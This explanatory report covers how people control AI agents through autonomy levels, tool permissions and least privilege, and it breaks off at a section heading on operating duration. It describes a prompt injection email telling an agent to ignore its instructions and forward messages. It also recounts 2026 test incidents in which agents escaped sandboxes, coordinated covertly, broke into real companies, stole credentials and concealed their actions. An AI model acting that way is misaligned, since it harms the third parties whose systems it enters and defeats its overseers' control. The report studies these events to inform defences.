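# Human control over AI autonomy: tool access, operating duration and return of control under competition

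## Capability, tool access and autonomy

An AI agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it take actions, such as running code or sending messages, over many steps. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent plans, acts, checks the result and continues until it finishes or needs a person. Whoever builds or uses an agent must therefore decide which tools it can use, how long it runs between human decisions, which actions need approval, and how a person takes back control. The agent's skill does not determine these choices. A company may have good reasons to supervise a very able agent closely, but may drop that supervision if a rival's agents work faster without it. Governments can face the same pressure from one another.

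*Trustworthy agents in practice*, a post published in April 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of an agent filing receipts from a business trip. The user provides photographs of the receipts. The agent transcribes each one, picks out the amount and vendor, assigns a category and submits the claim through the employer's expense system. If the system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent has no information about the cap, so it may stop and ask whether to fetch the expense policy from a shared drive. If the user agrees, it reads the policy, revises its plan and continues.

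Anthropic divides such an agent into four parts. The model interprets the receipts and plans the steps. The harness is the software around the model that passes it information, runs its tool calls and enforces its permissions. In this example, it might flag any amount over a hundred dollars or hold every claim until the user confirms it. Tools are the functions the agent uses to read from or act on the world outside the model, such as email or the expense software. Without them, the agent can read a receipt but cannot file it. The environment is where all of this runs, and it affects the stakes because the same agent can reach different data on a corporate laptop than on a personal phone.

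The word "agent" has no standard meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with one from Anthropic that depends on whether the model directs its own process and tool use. OpenAI's definition requires independence, so an agent that asks its user before every step would barely qualify. That makes it an awkward starting point for studying human control, because people can change how often an agent asks. Using the term loosely also causes practical problems. Lassiter and Bent cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent, and hesitated to type a prompt because they could not tell how much activity it would set off.

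### Three properties that vary separately

Capability is what a system can do when it has the tools and the time. Testers judge it by results. A flight-booking agent passes if a reservation exists in the airline's database, regardless of what the agent reports. Engineers at Anthropic point out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together, so a capability score reflects both.

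Tool access is the set of tools, data, credentials and networks an agent can reach. Autonomy is the extent to which people have set an agent up to act without human involvement. One measure of autonomy is operating duration, the time or number of actions between human decisions.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, use two examples to show that tool access (which they call "agency") and autonomy can vary independently. One agent can use only a calculator but has much autonomy, because it runs continuously in the background of an application and works through large volumes of sums without supervision. Another has many tools but little autonomy, because it keeps asking its user for feedback before continuing.

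Feng and colleagues define a "user" as whoever issues the initial request, which may be another AI agent. A medical agent that checks every step with the chatbot that called it would therefore count as having low autonomy, even if no person saw any of the exchange. A measure of human control should count only human involvement.

Capability is harder to separate from tool access than either is from autonomy. If a developer removes code execution from a research agent, the agent can no longer analyse a dataset, so its capability as a working system falls along with its access. If the developer instead requires the agent to ask permission before running code, the agent has less autonomy but the same capability, because it can still do the analysis when a person approves it.

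### The user's role as a measure of autonomy

Engineers drew up scales of autonomy long before language models existed. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied vehicles that people control remotely to search under water and recover objects. They described ten levels of automation, at a time when people tended to describe a system as either automated or not. The levels range from a human doing the job to a computer deciding for itself whether to act and whether to tell anyone. At the levels in between, the computer suggests an action, carries it out once the human approves, or carries it out unless the human stops it in time.

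Feng and colleagues define their levels of autonomy by the user's role, which can be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. To show that the role is a design choice, they keep everything else the same at every level. The model can operate a graphical interface, the user and the agent share one computer, and the tools are interface navigation, web browsing, code execution and document writing. The user always asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

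At level 1, the user is the operator and does the planning. The agent suggests queries when the user opens a search engine, summarises a report on request, and offers code completions when the user moves to a code editor to chart some data. It executes nothing unless the user invokes it or approves its suggestion. The user also makes judgements of preference, such as which data source to trust.

A collaborator (level 2) shares the work with the agent. The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it directly, giving the agent the reading and summarising but keeping the hypotheses and data analysis. When the agent meets a paywall, it tells the user, who decides that the agent can skip the article. If the agent starts repeating one search or inventing references, the user can take over at any time. This level needs a way to pass control in both directions and a shared view of progress.

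At level 3, the consultant level, the user may no longer be able to take over directly. The agent plans and carries out most of the task and asks the user for expertise and preferences, such as which strand of the literature to examine more closely. The user can ask to see the research questions before any quantitative work begins, and the agent rewrites the plan. The user can also pause the agent, comment and request changes, but cannot directly edit its output.

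At level 4, the user is an approver, and the agent contacts them only when it is stuck or needs approval for an action. Before the run, the user may specify situations that require approval, such as every login screen. The agent shows its plan but does not wait for comments. When preparing a report, for example, it asks for passwords at the login screens, skips other articles it cannot open, chooses its own datasets, and asks the user again when an analysis tool requires an access key. Before compiling the report, it proposes a casual, bullet-point format, which the user approves or rejects. A level 3 agent might instead have asked what the report should look like.

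At level 5, the user is an observer, who receives a finished report with code analysis and figures, and a log of how the agent produced it. The agent works around each obstacle by itself, and the user can only watch or switch everything off. Feng and colleagues doubt that this is worth the risk in most cases, because small errors compound over many steps with nobody to catch them. They see a case for it where the material is so complex that a person's corrections would make the result worse, or where the agent works in a sealed environment and its mistakes cannot affect anything outside it.

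These scenarios are sketches. They show that one set of parts can support five different designs, but not which design would produce the best report. Feng and colleagues also assigned levels to products that existed in June 2025: Microsoft Copilot (operator), OpenAI's Operator (collaborator), Google's Deep Research (consultant) and the coding agent Devin (approver). A product can span levels when the level depends more on the action than on the agent. In Anthropic's applications, for example, users can choose "always allow", "needs approval" or "block" for each action, so the same agent may read a calendar freely but need permission to send an invitation.

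Autonomy scales of this kind easily end up measuring ability. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) defines six levels of scientific autonomy and warns that they describe human intervention and "do not by themselves measure intelligence or scientific merit". Yet the top level is for a system that can identify important problems and create new concepts. Those are abilities, so a mediocre system that nobody supervised would have no clear place on the scale.

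### Capability as a ceiling

One remedy is to rate capability and permission on separate scales. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), who work at ExxonMobil, propose this in *Separating Capability from Permission* for companies that have to approve agents one by one. They designed the scheme to fit the firm's existing risk reviews and modelled it on the ordinary workplace, where an employee may be able to do something but still have to ask first. One scale, C1 to C5, rates what a system can do, and the other, A1 to A5, states what the organisation allows it to do. A system's capability rating sets the highest permission level it can be given.

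| Capability | What the system can do | Highest permission | What that permission means |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Recognise patterns or reason at a low level, and return a result when called | A1, "hands on" | The agent runs a bounded task only when a person invokes it |
| C2 | Reason well enough to help a person decide | A2, "instructions on" | The agent recommends and people carry out every action |
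| C3 | Reason, plan and call tools to complete a task that a person has defined | A3, "eyes on" | The agent acts under supervision, with approval, a way to reverse the action, or some other mitigation |
| C4 | Plan and complete an open-ended workflow from a goal | A4, "mind on" | People set goals and limits beforehand and do not approve steps, even irreversible ones |
| C5 | Run, monitor and adapt a whole operation | A5, "mind off" | People set policy and the agent decides and acts within it |

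An agent's permission level may not exceed its capability level. Below that ceiling, reviewers consider the possible harm, whether people can reverse the agent's actions, who answers for a failure and what safeguards exist. If the risk is too high at one level, they consider a lower one, down to A1. An application that is too risky even at A1 needs a redesign before deployment. Zheng and colleagues add that no agent should have more autonomy than the organisation is prepared to be accountable for. The autonomy permitted to the same system can therefore vary with context. *ARC* (2026), a governance scheme for robots, gives the example of a system that can run a warehouse autonomously but has no authority to work the same way in a care home, even though its abilities are unchanged.

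The ExxonMobil group's main case is an agent system that finds and repairs gaps in a data platform fed by live sensors on drilling equipment. A supervising agent takes a request in plain language and divides it among four specialised agents, which check data quality, analyse job logs and look for gaps in two kinds of data store. When asked to "find and fix data gaps", the system locates a gap, searches the logs for its cause and triggers a job to load the missing data. Each specialised agent rates C3 and reasons in no more than three or four steps. The whole system rates C4 because it breaks a goal into parts and coordinates the agents that handle them. Rating each component separately would have set the ceiling too low.

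The company runs its C4 system at A3, although a C4 system could run at A4, with no one checking individual steps. This kind of repair job (a "backfill") can corrupt data that other systems depend on, lower data quality without any visible sign, or waste a lot of computing. So a person monitors the results, approves the consequential actions and can reverse them. A3 was acceptable because people can check the output against the true state of the data, the chains of reasoning are short, and the repairs are reversible. The company could also have chosen A2, where the system would recommend repairs and people would run them. It can move between A2 and A3 without re-rating the system's capability.

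The case for reversibility is a little weaker than it looks here, because someone has to notice a bad repair before it can be undone, and Zheng and colleagues list silent damage to data quality among the dangers. Their second deployment, where mistakes can't be reversed, is an assistant for oil-field engineers, who face about 20,000 unstructured field reports a year. It rates C3 but runs at A2. Nobody can check its conclusions against an independent record, and a wrongly sized piece of equipment stays wrong once a crew has installed it down the well. When the assistant gives its conclusions as advice, an engineer can still catch such a mistake.

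Both cases illustrate the method without testing it against an alternative, and Zheng and colleagues did the rating themselves. They leave it to future work to test whether other reviewers would assign the same levels. The ceiling also fits open-ended work better than narrow work, because the permission scale rises with the scope of an agent's effects as well as with its independence, from a single local task at A1 to a whole organisation at A5. If reviewers rated the unattended calculator agent C1, the ceiling would confine it to A1, where an agent acts only when a person invokes it, although leaving it to do sums in the background seems harmless. Zheng and colleagues do remark that a less capable system may get more freedom within a tightly limited scope, but their ceilings don't allow for that.

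### Whether autonomy follows capability

In an earlier scheme, autonomy appears to be inseparable from capability. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, define six levels of autonomy: no AI, AI as a tool, as a consultant, as a collaborator, as an expert and as a fully autonomous agent. (These names describe the AI's role, whereas in the scheme of Feng and colleagues the consultant is the human.) A certain degree of capability "unlocks" each level. They estimate that full autonomy probably requires an artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with broad human-like abilities, that performs at an exceptional level or beyond.

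The objection is weaker than it looks. Morris and colleagues write, "Increasing capabilities unlock new interaction paradigms, but do not determine them." They give the example of driving. Even when driverless cars are widely available, people will have reasons to use an ordinary car, such as teaching a learner, holding a licensing exam, or driving in weather the sensors can't handle. Similarly, a developer might build a general intelligence and choose not to let it act alone. This is close to Zheng's ceiling, in which capability limits the sensible choices and people choose among them.

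Developers can leave an agent unattended even if it lacks the capability to work well alone. Morris and colleagues marked full autonomy as "not yet unlocked" in 2023, but two years later Feng and colleagues placed two existing research systems at their observer level: Voyager, which plays the game Minecraft, and The AI Scientist, which automates research. Both classifications can hold because "unlocked" means that a way of working is likely to succeed and find users. Capability therefore limits autonomy only if people adopt that limit as a rule and follow it.

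Capability does constrain the design, because some designs require the agent to judge when to involve the user. A consultant-level agent works well only if it can recognise when the user has something to contribute. An approver-level agent has to identify which of its actions are consequential, which Feng and colleagues call hard to do reliably. Morris and colleagues likewise expect the higher levels to depend on skills such as learning when to ask a human for help. A developer who wants an agent that acts alone most of the time and stops at the right moments may therefore find that the model cannot do this, and may have to settle for one that stops at fixed points.

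The test that Feng and colleagues propose for measuring autonomy fits poorly with their claim that autonomy is a free choice. In an "assisted evaluation", an agent first attempts a set of tasks without help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is rated level 5. Otherwise, a standby user gives approvals, as at level 4, and then adds advice, as at level 3, until the agent passes. The least help it needs to pass determines its level. But a better model in the same harness would need less help and so score higher, even if nobody had changed how often it must consult its user. The procedure therefore finds the highest level at which the agent still works, rather than the level its developer picked. This is a ceiling in Zheng's sense, and it would be useful for the autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues want third parties to issue, since those would state a maximum.

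*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks systems on a scale of autonomy, where each higher level involves less input from the user and less code written by the developer. It argues that "the more autonomous the system, the more we cede human control" and concludes that nobody should build systems at the highest level. This recommendation makes sense only if developers can choose how much autonomy to allow, whatever their models become able to do.

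### When an agent can exceed its permission

A more serious difficulty, and a practical one, is that an agent can sometimes do more than its permission level allows, and might do so. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives a useful notation for this problem. Let *K* be the set of actions that an agent can technically produce with its model, tools, credentials and environment. Let *A* be the maximum authority that the responsible person or organisation has declared, and *A*<sub>eff</sub> the authority in force at a given moment, which always lies within *A*. Being able to take an action does not give the agent authority to take it. For example, a research agent may be able to send a valid order to a stockbroker even though its authority excludes placing orders. Such orders are in *K* but outside *A*<sub>eff</sub>, and some control has to block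 actions like these.

How reliably a rule constrains an agent depends on where the developer puts it. Suppose an agent must never submit an expense claim without the user's confirmation. If the developer writes this rule into the text that the model reads, an unconfirmed claim becomes less likely. If the developer programs the harness to refuse the submission until a confirmation arrives, the claim is blocked whatever the model outputs. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* makes the same distinction between the model and its instructions, which influence what an agent proposes, and a governance system, which determines which consequential actions go ahead.

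Tool access matters even when an agent is not disobedient. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that the agent will process. Anthropic gives the example of an email that tells the agent to ignore its previous instructions and forward the last ten messages to a stranger. A model that complies breaks its user's rule because it treats an outsider's text as a command. Anthropic trains its models to recognise such text, monitors traffic and hires outside testers, but it tells customers that these safeguards are not guaranteed to work and that they should think carefully about which tools and data they give an agent.

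The A3 permission in the ExxonMobil case depends on controls outside the model, without which it would only describe the company's intentions. Each request carries the identity of the person who made it through the supervising agent to the tool. The program limits how many times an agent can loop and keeps an audit record that nobody can alter. Zheng and colleagues credit these controls with preventing an unsanctioned move up to A4.

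Some enforcement depends on people, and a capable agent can weaken it. Feng and colleagues warn that an agent with aims contrary to its user's might gradually persuade an inattentive approver to accept risky actions. They also compare two agents in a test of whether an AI can earn money by itself, which the level 5 agent passes and the level 4 agent fails. If the level 4 agent failed only because it needed one click of approval from a user, the two carry much the same risk, even though a safety framework might conclude that the level 4 agent is safer.

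## Tool access: what an agent is able to touch

A developer who controls an agent's tools can rule out some actions. How well this works depends on several settings, most of which somebody chooses before the agent starts.

### The path of a tool call

Suppose a small company uses an agent to handle its invoices. A supplier emails a bill, and the agent has to read it, compare it with the order and pay it. The model has no connection to the mailbox and can only output text, so it outputs a structured request that names a tool and the message to read. The harness checks the request against the agent's permissions and either runs the tool or returns a refusal. If the tool runs, it signs in to the mail server, fetches the message and passes the text back to the harness, which adds it to what the model reads next. The model then outputs another request, perhaps to look up the order.

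The designer decides beforehand which tools an agent has. The harness gives the model a list of them, and a request for anything else fails. The list limits the agent more when the tools are narrow. If an agent can run any command on a computer, removing its email tool achieves little, because it can probably write a program that sends email.

The designer can separate reading from writing at the permission check. An agent that can only read messages may misreport them, but it cannot delete or alter them. The check can also limit which files and accounts the agent can reach, for example to one folder of invoices instead of the whole mailbox.

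The tool needs credentials. If it signs in as the employee who set up the agent, it can open everything that employee can. The company can instead give the agent its own account with fewer rights. It can then tell from the logs which actions were the agent's, and it can close the account without locking anyone out.

A network filter can allow traffic only to the mail server and the bank. Unlike the harness's check, it covers every program on the machine, including any the agent has written.

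Finally, access can expire. A credential may last for an hour, for one task, or until someone cancels it. In *When the sandbox won't hold*, Ramesh (2026) reports that Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, thinks a single assessment at the start of a long task is not enough. An agent can acquire new abilities as it works, and Alabi thinks each change should lead someone to reconsider which tools it can use and whether it should continue.

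### Least privilege in an invoice agent

Under the principle of least privilege, which is much older than AI agents, a program or person should have only the access the task needs. The invoice agent shows how much difference this makes. Suppose the company has £400,000 in its account, about thirty regular suppliers, and few bills above £5,000.

In one design, the agent has full use of the mailbox and the bank account. In the other, it can read emails but not send, move or delete them. It pays through a tool that accepts only a supplier's name and an amount. The tool looks up the supplier's bank details in a list that the agent cannot edit, and rejects any amount above £5,000.

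| One mistake | Full email and bank access | Read-only mail and a capped payment tool |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads £1,240.00 as £124,000 | It pays £124,000 | The tool refuses the payment |
| The agent reads £1,240 as £4,120 | It overpays by £2,880 | It overpays by £2,880 |
| The agent accepts a forged bill from a stranger | The stranger may receive up to £400,000 | The tool refuses, because the stranger is not on the list |
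| The agent accepts a forged bill that uses a real supplier's name and a stranger's bank details | The stranger may receive up to £400,000 | The real supplier receives up to £5,000 |
| The agent deletes the wrong folder while tidying the mailbox | The company loses its records | The agent cannot delete anything |

With full access, one mistake can cost the company everything in the account, and it may never recover the money. The capped tool limits the worst single mistake to a £5,000 payment to a business that the company knows and can ask for a refund. The restrictions do not make the agent better at reading invoices, as the £2,880 overpayment shows.

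Even with a cap on each payment, eighty payments of £5,000 would empty the account, so the tool also needs a limit on the total, perhaps £20,000 a week. The agent must also be unable to edit the list of suppliers. If it could update a supplier's bank details whenever it received an email announcing a change, the limit on recipients would offer very little protection.

### Prompt injection

Anyone who can email the company can attempt a prompt injection by hiding instructions for the agent in an invoice. The attack can work because the model receives its user's instructions and the email's contents in one sequence of text.

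The email in the previous section, which tells an agent to forward the last ten messages to a stranger, works as an attack only if the agent has three things at once: access to private data (the messages), exposure to text from someone its user has no reason to trust, and an outward channel through which the data can leave. An agent that reads strangers' email but has no private data has nothing to leak. If it reads confidential files and can send email but never sees outside text, the attacker can't instruct it. If it has no outward channel, the data stays inside the company even if the agent tries to obey the instruction.

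Each tool may look harmless on its own, and the danger appears only when an agent has all three. The outward channel is easy to overlook because it need not be a tool for sending messages. An agent that can fetch web pages can send information out by including it in the web address it requests. In the restricted invoice design, the payment tool is the only outward channel left. If it had a free-text reference field, the agent could put private information there, although only a known supplier would receive it.

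Breaking up the combination protects against data theft, but not against damage. An agent that reads strangers' email and can delete files may delete them on a stranger's orders, even if it cannot send data out. The cap on payments limits damage because it applies whatever the reason for a request. The tool refuses a £124,000 payment whether the model misread a decimal point or followed a hidden instruction.

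### Tactics for adjusting access

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, May 2026) sets out ways to adjust an agent's access in settings with strict legal duties, such as public offices. It takes its five levels of autonomy from Feng and colleagues and adds five levels of access. At level 1, the agent only reasons about text that people supply. Level 2 adds safe local tools, and level 3 adds outside sources that the agent can read but not change. At level 4, it can make changes that are easy to undo, such as saving a draft, and at level 5, it can make changes that are hard to undo, such as a payment or a final submission.

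Safin and Balta agree with Feng and colleagues that a designer can set access and autonomy separately, but argue that only some combinations are sensible. The more an agent does alone, the fewer chances a person has to correct it, so its access should shrink to what the model can handle without help. They think an agent could scan new legislation all day and post briefings to an internal dashboard, because it only reads official sources. An agent that updates official records could also be acceptable if an official starts every step.

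Three of their tactics change access. "Tool provisioning" means adding or removing tools, so that the same model might have read-only use of a database in one office and permission to write to it in another. "Tool fencing" keeps a tool but narrows it, either by restricting what it can reach (one collection of documents, for example) or by restricting the values it accepts. The capped payment tool is an example of the latter. "Write staging" places a draft between the agent's action and the official record. If the draft is wrong, somebody discards it and the record stays as it was. (Their other three tactics concern human involvement: fixed pauses, pauses that the agent starts, and delegation to other agents.)

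Write staging is based on the fact that whether people can undo an action depends on the action itself, regardless of who authorised it. A manager's approval makes a mistaken payment less likely but does not help recover the money.

The evidence is two worked examples. In one, a public body receives a stream of PDFs, emails and receipts, and an agent sorts each item, summarises it and emails it to the responsible unit. The designers restricted the agent's access to the existing document system so that it could make no changes beyond sorting and dispatch, then gave it new tools for extracting text and sending email. As the sorting became more accurate, they decided that an expert needed to confirm only the items with low confidence scores. They omitted write staging because they classed the emails as reversible and expected the recipients to notice errors. But the emails seem less reversible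 than that, because someone who receives the wrong file can return it but has already seen the personal data in it.

The other example matches applicants with public funding programmes. An agent turns each programme's conditions into executable rules and writes them to a database without a person approving each rule, while a fence stops the rules from reaching other systems. Safin and Balta put this at level 4, where changes are easy to undo, yet they later refer to "the risk of irreversible rule generation". If the people who devised the scale have trouble applying it, others probably will too. Safin and Balta report no error rates for either system and no comparison with a version that lacks the tactics, and they leave empirical validation to future work. The examples show that engineers can build agents this way, but not how much harm the tactics prevent.

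Safin and Balta recommend fencing because the tool rejects a forbidden request whatever the model outputs. This holds only while the software that rejects requests works as intended, and in 2026 several companies found that theirs did not.

### Tests that reached real organisations

To test whether their models can break into computers, developers give them artificial targets inside a sealed environment, or sandbox. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of this kind that went wrong in July 2026. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks that involve finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI had removed some of the safeguards that its public models have, to see everything the models could do.

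The agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another. Some tasks required installing software, so the agents could reach an internal service that downloaded software packages from the internet. They exploited unknown flaws in this service to leave messages for one another and get onto the internet. They then looked for the test's answers and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Of the tasks they discussed in their messages, 93% came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Many agents already had the answer they needed but continued because they had read online that the grading would require more. OpenAI's version did not require more, so the intrusion gained them nothing.

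The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials for its internal systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with public models and datasets. According to a later Hugging Face timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected to the test and a related test. The agents also read some records of search queries. OpenAI also says that some of its agents copied private test data into a public dataset, and that others gained administrator access to one of its own research clusters.

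OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a package service outage in early July did not know how significant this was. They repaired the service and restarted the tests. They thought the agents could reach only the package store, but the agents could also reach anything the store could.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its records of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs a Claude model gained unauthorised access to real systems, at three organisations in all. The models were looking for a hidden piece of information on a simulated network. They were told they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular,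 the firm that supplied the test environment.

The harm varied by model. Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from one company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. The package ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company, and the model then took and used that company's credentials. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it identified the target as real.

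Anthropic considers these incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the models' training. That fairly explains how the models reached the internet. The sentence about having no internet access did not restrict them, and it did some harm by giving them reason to treat whatever they found as part of the exercise. Anthropic's account explains less well the behaviour of Opus 4.7, which recognised in all four of its runs that the company was real and carried on.

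The behaviour occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, so it was rare even where the mistake in the setup made it possible. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, reported in August that an initial scan of its own tests found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. But developers run these tests in very large numbers, and more cases followed. Anadolu reports that in August the UK's AI Security Institute described a test in which Mythos used fake accounts imitating real people to get into a service, then tried to hide what it had done. A day later, Meta disclosed that one of its models had breached another company during a test by Irregular. The Straits Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says* (2026) reports at least four Anthropic cases by mid-October.

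India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, disclosed on 15 October that several AI companies had reported their own agents to it. Aryan reports in *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent* that the agents had read business records that included personal data and confidential material. The agents were working on the open internet, so the limit that failed was the scope of the task. The Indian Express' *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents* describes one agent that was using information from an American company and ended up in the systems of an Indian firm that did work for that company. A government official told the newspaper that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed the agents and that the damage was relatively limited.

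*India Says AI Agents From Multiple Providers Accessed Personal and Confidential Data* compares the Indian incident with one in Australia, where OpenAI apologised in September after its agents had accessed four government websites. The agents wrote files to one of them, a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that they accessed anyone's medical records. In India the agents did read personal data, but CERT-In mentioned no hacking of the kind that Hugging Face suffered. The agents used credentials that organisations had left exposed and cloud accounts with more rights than they needed, so least privilege would have helped on the victims' side too.

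An individual can cause the same kind of incident. WorkOS, which sells login software to developers, traced a breach of one of its internal tools to a security researcher whose agent had left the test environment where the researcher meant to run a benchmark in isolation, according to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026). Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) adds that the agent obtained customer data, which the researcher says they deleted and did not share, and that WorkOS admitted its own security failings.

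Hugging Face noticed its intruder, but none of the Indian organisations did, and neither did the two companies Anthropic had reached by the end of July. When the target doesn't notice an intrusion, the public learns of it only if the developer looks for it and decides to report it.

### Whether the agents "went rogue"

Headlines often called these agents "rogue", but several researchers object to the word. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, says the agent did what it was asked to do, by cheating. In Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face*, Oli Buckley of Loughborough University compares the agent to a dog sent to fetch a ball with the garden gate open, which goes to the park if the easiest ball to find is there. On this view, people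 set a goal, relaxed the controls and underestimated how far the models would go to reach it.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, partly agrees. He told Scientific American that the models had not developed malicious goals of their own, but that "rogue" is a fair word for behaviour so far from what OpenAI intended. Breaking into another company was clearly not an acceptable way to do the task.

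Hobbhahn's version fits the records better. In some of the reasoning OpenAI published, agents noted that the attack was arguably unauthorised and then continued. One held back until another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead, which it treated as permission. Prompt injection exploits the same weakness, but here no outsider had planted the text. Other agents read the same messages and refused to take part. None of this requires an agent with plans of its own, but it shows that the agents, unlike the dog, were not simply unaware of the limits.

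John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, also doubts the "rogue AI" reading and distrusts the companies' accounts because stories about powerful models attract investors. Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, told Anadolu that there are now too many incidents to dismiss as publicity. The order of events in July supports Schneier. Hugging Face reported the intrusion without knowing whose models were responsible, five days before OpenAI said they were its own.

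The disagreement affects how much people can expect from limits on access. If the problem was access that had been left open, closing it should be enough. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, thinks OpenAI should have found a way to disconnect the test from the outside world entirely. But the outside researchers who studied the incident think better security will not be enough as agents become more capable, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). One reason, Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen says in Live Science, is that the skill OpenAI was testing, exploiting flaws in software, is also the skill that defeats containment.

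Limits on access and changes to the model's behaviour are probably both needed. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often its model tried to compromise the infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the harness and instructions of the public ChatGPT product. OpenAI made this measurement itself, after an embarrassing result on the same test. Even a hundredfold reduction leaves some attempts for the sandbox to stop.

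### The cost of restriction

Safin and Balta note that an agent under too many constraints offers little practical benefit. In their extreme case, the agent summarises a document that a person has pasted in, and the person then copies the summary into another system by hand. The restricted invoice agent has the same problem on a smaller scale. It cannot pay a new supplier, settle a bill for £6,000 or reply to a question about a late payment. A person has to do each of these, and if they come up often enough, the company may see little reason to keep the agent.

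Jason Keirstead, the technology chief of the security firm LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the agents in OpenAI's test did not need the package service. OpenAI could perhaps have copied a fixed set of packages into the sandbox beforehand. But an agent that needed another package would then have failed for a reason unrelated to its skill, and the test would have understated the model's ability. Anthropic describes a similar difficulty, which is that internet access makes a test more realistic but also more dangerous.

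Restrictions can also block legitimate work. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. These safeguards limited the models' answers, not their tools, but the effect was much the same. Hugging Face switched to a model it could run on its own machines. Stronger isolation also takes developers more time and money. OpenAI says its new controls took substantial engineering effort and delayed its research, and that some of its work was still paused in late August pending upgrades.

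Users can undo careful access limits in a few seconds. When an agent stops because it lacks one file, the user can share that file, or share the whole drive and never have the problem again. Users notice the delay more readily than the added risk, so they are tempted to grant broad access, just as they are tempted to click through approval prompts. The excessive cloud rights and exposed passwords that CERT-In found in India look like the result of many such choices, although the agency did not say how they came about. Narrow access is easier to keep if the harness reports exactly which permission was missing and lets the user grant only that one, for that task, with an expiry date.

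## Operating duration: how long an agent runs without a human decision

An agent with narrow access can still do a lot of harm if nobody reviews its work for long enough. The invoice agent could overpay a supplier every evening until someone checked the accounts. The number of such mistakes depends on the agent's operating duration, which is the time between human decisions.

Operating duration, the time an agent runs without a human decision, is easy to confuse with the length of the task and the agent's total running time. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a fault that would take a skilled person two hours. The agent works for 10 minutes, asks which of two repairs the programmer prefers, and then works for another 15. The task is two hours long in human working time, the agent's total running time is 25 minutes, and its longest stretch without a human decision is 15 minutes.

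The best-known figures for how long agents can work are METR's time horizons, which measure tasks by how long they take people. A model with a five-hour horizon has not necessarily run for five hours or been left alone for that long. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns against reading horizons as the time an agent runs on its own, and adds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

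### How METR fits a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

METR hires professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and times them as they do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, or an expert's estimate where METR has no reliable timings. Agents attempted each task about eight times in the original work, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and now make six attempts. Software scores the results, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent passed by exploiting the scoring.

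Success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve to this decline, using the logarithm of human time. One way to write the curve is

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>β</sup>)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *P*(*t*) is the agent's chance of success, and β sets how steeply the curve falls. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5 it was 4 hours 50 minutes, the example that AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of METR's researchers, uses to explain the measure.

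The people METR timed were new to each task, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who knew the project would probably be faster. The tasks are also tidier than most work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that a computer can score all of them, that none involves other agents, and that very few penalize mistakes. He takes these points from METR's own paper but thinks they mean the benchmark reveals almost nothing about real work. That goes too far, since the tasks still allow comparisons between models. But the lack of penalties matters a great deal to someone deciding how long to leave an agent alone, because an agent that deletes the wrong file in a METR task can often try again.

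### The latest values

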